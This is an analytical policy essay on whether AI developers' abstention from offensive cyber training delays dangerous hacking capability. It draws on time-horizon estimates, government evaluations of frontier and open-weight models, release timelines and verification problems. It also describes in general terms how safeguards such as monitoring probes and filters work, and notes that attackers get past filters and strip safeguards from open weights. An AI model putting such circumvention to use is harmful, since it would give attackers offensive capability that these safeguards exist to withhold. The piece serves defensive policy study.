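To find out how long abstention delays misuse-relevant skill, one has to convert a gap in skill into time. Time horizons make this fairly easy. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assigned an expert completion time to each task in a set of short, self-contained security problems. It timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then worked out the task length, in expert time, that each model could complete 80% of the time using at most 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

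In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose an abstaining developer's model manages only a fraction r of its rival's horizon, and both keep growing at the same rate. The abstaining developer reaches the rival's present level after d months, when r × 2^(d/T) = 1. Solving for d gives

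d = T × log₂(1/r)

The table shows the delay in months for both of AISI's estimates.

| Fraction of the rival's horizon (r) | Delay if T = 8 | Delay if T = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 16.0 | 9.4 |

A model with half its rival's horizon is one doubling behind, so its delay equals the doubling time. When progress is faster, the same shortfall means a shorter delay. The delays may already be shorter than those in the last column, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI doesn't know whether these were isolated jumps or the start of a faster trend.

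The 4.7-month estimate is uncertain. Leaving out any one model changes it slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also points out that AI models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

The formula assumes that r stays fixed. If abstention instead slows the growth of the skill, so that the horizon doubles every T′ months, the delay in getting from H₀ to a longer horizon L is

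d = (T′ − T) × log₂(L/H₀)

If the abstaining developer's horizon doubled every 6 months and its rival's every 4.7 months (both figures are invented), then starting from one hour, the abstaining developer would reach eight hours 3.9 months after its rival and 64 hours 7.8 months after. But if general training eventually teaches everything that security tasks would have taught, r rises towards 1 and the delay disappears. A single comparison between two models can't distinguish these cases, so one would need to follow an abstaining developer and its rivals over several generations.

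AISI calculates from measurements by METR, a research non-profit, that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for security tasks. Hacking skill has evidently grown at about the same pace as programming skill. This weakly suggests that hacking skill is a by-product of general training, but the two would also have grown at similar rates if developers had steadily expanded training in both.

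### Why test scores won't do

Using the ratio of two models' test scores as r gives the wrong delay. In an invented example, a rival's model completes four-hour tasks half the time and an abstaining developer's model completes two-hour tasks half the time, so r is 0.5 and the true delay is 4.7 months. Suppose each model's chance of success on a task of length h is 1/(1 + h/H), where H is the task length it completes half the time.

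| Length of tasks in the test | Rival's score | Abstaining model's score | Ratio of scores | Delay if the ratio were r (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 89% | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 33% | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 64 hours | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.52 | 4.5 |

The apparent delay grows from less than two weeks to four and a half months as the test gets harder, even though the two models stay the same. On an easy test, the gap almost disappears because both models score near the maximum. If success fell more steeply with length, the ratio on the hardest test could drop below 0.5 and exaggerate the delay.

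The formula has the same problem with actual scores. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5, it gives a delay of a day and a half using the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any success, three and a half months using full Firefox exploits, and eight months using complete OSS-Fuzz exploits. None of these is a real estimate of how far Opus 5 was behind.

Calculating r properly requires time horizons for both models on the same tasks. AISI's current tasks can hardly provide these for the strongest models, so longer tasks would be needed first. The longest current task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate horizons.

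### How long a skill stayed exclusive

Release dates are cruder but more direct evidence. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners. About three and a half months later, on 24 July, it released Opus 5 for general sale. AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking a small, weakly defended company network, although only Mythos Preview had completed the industrial range.

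This interval doesn't measure the effect of abstention because, according to Anthropic, neither model was explicitly trained in hacking, so the comparison doesn't include a model that was. An Opus 5 trained on network attacks might have far surpassed Mythos Preview. The interval does show how long Anthropic took to go from a restricted model with this skill to one anyone can buy, though the latter has safeguards that block most attacks.

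The skill was exclusive for an even shorter time if other companies' models are counted. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the same period as Mythos Preview, completed the simulated company network "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested also completed it in 3 of 10, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its assessment of what the best models can do. The start of any period of exclusivity therefore depends on which version one counts.

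Exploit development took longer. After three and a half months, Opus 5 still produced fewer full Firefox exploits than Mythos Preview and far fewer than Mythos 5, although it had caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If abstaining from offensive training delays any skill, exploit development is the most likely one, though the models also differ in other ways.

### From one model to the world

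A delay for one developer isn't necessarily a delay for everyone. Suppose a developer would have reached some dangerous skill in month t, and abstaining pushes this back by d months. If a rival reaches the skill in month s, the first appearance of the skill anywhere moves by

min(d, s − t)

or by nothing at all if the rival was going to get there first. With an invented delay of eight months and a rival two months behind, the world gains two months.

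The skill would be delayed longer if more developers abstained, but each one would not add the same amount of delay. In another invented example, companies A, B and C would reach the skill in January, March and July, and abstaining would delay each of them by eight months. If only A abstains, the skill first appears in March. If A and B abstain, it appears in July, at company C. If all three abstain, it appears in September. C's participation adds only two months, but without it the skill appears in July however long A and B wait.

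The first company to build a model with the skill may also keep it away from attackers. If the model is closed, people can use it only through the company's service, which can include monitoring and filters. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it privately, and removing its safeguards is often easy. Misuse could therefore depend more on when an open model gains the skill than on when the first closed model does.

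AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow security tasks. On these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. The longer figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts the range results less because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on a range lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

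Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, although DeepSeek got less far.

These figures describe the months before the largest jump. AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will repeat what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved. The first partial answer came in July 2026, when AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model developed by China's Moonshot AI, which planned to release the weights later that month.

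On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about level with Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier and averaged 16. The leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so.

Kimi K3 was much further behind in exploit development. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading models did so on about 20. Counting partial progress, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports 76.2% for the leading US models. Mythos Preview had achieved code execution on 21 flaws in April, so the lag in this skill was already more than three months, and there was no sign yet of how long it would last.

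Abstention by closed developers is therefore most likely to matter for exploit development. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's shortfall. A model that learns from a stronger model's answers can learn only what those answers contain. If closed models write plenty of ordinary code for outsiders but few exploits, models trained on their answers would become good at programming but poor at developing exploits, as Kimi K3 seems to be. Safeguards that block exploit requests would have this effect too, however, so a developer wouldn't need to abstain from offensive training to get it.

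### Adding the missing training later

Anyone with an open model's weights can add the security training its developer left out. In the published experiments, such training raised scores by between almost nothing and about 14 percentage points, mostly on short puzzles. It may help newer models more. Kimi K3 never completed an exploit on ExploitBench, so training that rewarded only complete exploits would teach it little. But it earned about a third of the available flags, most of which mark earlier steps, so rewarding partial progress could give it enough of a mix of successes and failures to learn from.

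States have more resources to draw on. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that countries with enough computing power could train specialised systems to find flaws in a particular target's software. It cites experts who warn that China's cyber ranges for practising attacks on critical infrastructure could generate training data on the best attack paths. Abstention by Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect such a programme, except where it relied on copying their models.

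IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind US ones, and projected that adversaries would match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November or sooner. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks in June, three months earlier than projected. Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench suggests that adversaries may not match Mythos Preview at exploit development by November unless someone trains a model for it directly.

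### The case for abstaining

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer abstaining from offensive training. According to SecurityWeek, the company says it deliberately made Opus 5 better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and Mowshowitz partly credits abstention for this gap. The advantage is that customers get a model that can find flaws in their code, while exploitation, the most dangerous step, remains harder.

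Lower skill also gives some protection when safeguards fail, though hardly any against a single exploit. An attacker who gets past the filters needs about two attempts, on average, to get a full Firefox exploit from Opus 5, and about one from Mythos 5. The difference is larger for attacks that need several exploits, as attacks on well-defended systems often do. IAPS describes a case in which Mythos Preview chained four flaws to break out of a browser and take over more of the computer. If four steps were each as hard as the Firefox test and independent of one another, Opus 5 would complete the chain in about one of every 13 attempts, and Mythos 5 in more than half.

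A model that is weaker at security tasks can also be given lighter safeguards, and so refuse fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic says it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable than Mythos 5 at security tasks. By that logic, if abstaining from offensive training kept a model weaker at these tasks, the model would be more useful to ordinary programmers.

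Opus 5 got only part of this benefit. Because its security skill approached that of Mythos 5 in some respects, Anthropic gave it nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and relaxed them only for finding flaws in source code. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic still expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, was the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar in class to those on Fable 5.1, so Anthropic did not rely on abstention alone for either model.

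### The case that abstention is moot

General training may supply the skill anyway. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) summarises AISI's argument, made in its report on GPT-5.5, that if offensive skill is a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. Digital Watch adds that the risk could rise even when developers don't explicitly optimise their models for security work.

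GPT-5.5 is a weak example of a model gaining offensive skill without being trained for it, because OpenAI had begun training models to find vulnerabilities before GPT-5.5's release and hasn't said how much of that training the model received. Opus 5 is a better example, if Anthropic's account of its training is right. Its complete exploits on ExploitBench would then show that a model can learn even the hardest skill without training on security tasks.

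The word "moot" is still too strong, because even a delay of a few months may help defenders who have a known list of flaws to fix. AISI likewise describes the lag before open models catch up as preparation time. The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. IAPS cites a 2024 survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment applied patches at least monthly. For an operator that patches once a year, a delay of 2.4 months might make no difference.

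### The case for training and restricting access

Defenders need offensive skill too. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own networks because a list of possible flaws doesn't show which ones an intruder could use. IAPS points out that such tests are too expensive for many organisations and that AI could make them cheaper and more frequent. It recommends giving makers of industrial equipment access to such AI and paying research institutions to find and fix flaws in open-source software. These recommendations depend on someone building a capable model.

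On this view, a developer should train the skill and control who can use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic also restricts access to its Mythos models, though it says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Anthropic's filtering system for Opus 5 uses a small program called a probe to monitor the model's internal activity during every conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Verified security professionals can apply to have some blocks removed.

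In several Anthropic products, a blocked request is not refused but answered by Opus 4.8, which is much worse at writing exploits. Restricting access therefore still depends partly on having a weaker model to fall back on.

Unlike abstention, restrictions can fail if someone gets around the filters or steals the weights, which makes the full skill available. Restricted access can also be unreliable for defenders. SecurityWeek reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because the Trump administration was concerned about foreign nationals using them, though the restrictions were later lifted. Defenders who depended on either model would have lost it at short notice.

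How much defenders would lose from abstention depends on which skills it affects. Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5, and many organisations take longer to install patches than to find flaws. A developer that abstains narrowly would preserve the ability to find flaws, which is the most widely useful defensive skill. Penetration testers would lose more, because their work consists of exploiting flaws and moving through networks. Selling an abstaining model to the general public and a fully trained one to verified defenders would avoid much of this conflict, but the dangerous model would then exist and someone would have to guard it.

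### Agreement and verification

The example with companies A, B and C leads to a stricter position, that abstaining is worthwhile only if the leading developers agree to it and outsiders can check compliance. A company that abstains alone bears the whole commercial cost and may delay the skill's first appearance by only a few weeks. If everyone abstains, each company loses less ground to the others and the skill is delayed for longer.

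A developer that abstains alone can keep the skill out of its own products, where customers might misuse it, but customers who want the skill can go elsewhere. For example, CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network.

Outsiders would struggle to verify that a developer has abstained from offensive training, because they mostly measure a model's skill, not its training. AISI and CAISI can test a model with its safeguards off and report how many exploits it completes. But they couldn't tell from that number whether the developer had trained the model on exploits. Opus 5's results show that a model could score highly without practising a single exploit task, and a small model might do badly after a lot of security training. Inspectors would need to see the training environments.

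Finding an environment that rewards exploits wouldn't prove a violation, because a developer needs one to test whether its model can write exploits. Inspectors would have to examine training runs, not just lists of tasks, to check whether the developer had ever used the scores to adjust a model's weights.

In its proposals for US policy in 2026, IAPS recommends funding CAISI so that the government can assess models' hacking skill independently, since most evaluations rely mainly on what developers report. It also wants to keep export controls on computing hardware, partly because computing power lets adversaries train more capable models. Independent testing would show how fast the skill is growing, and export controls could put foreign rivals further behind, but neither measure restricts what a developer with enough hardware may train on.

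A rule against offensive training would need to define it, and the most workable definition might depend on what the scoring program rewards. The rule could allow training in environments that reward causing a crash or repairing a flaw, and prohibit it in those that reward running an attacker's code or reading protected data. This would separate vulnerability discovery from exploit development, where Opus 5 and Kimi K3 both fell behind. A determined developer could still come close to the prohibited training, for example by rewarding a model for writing to a chosen place in memory without asking it to finish the attack.
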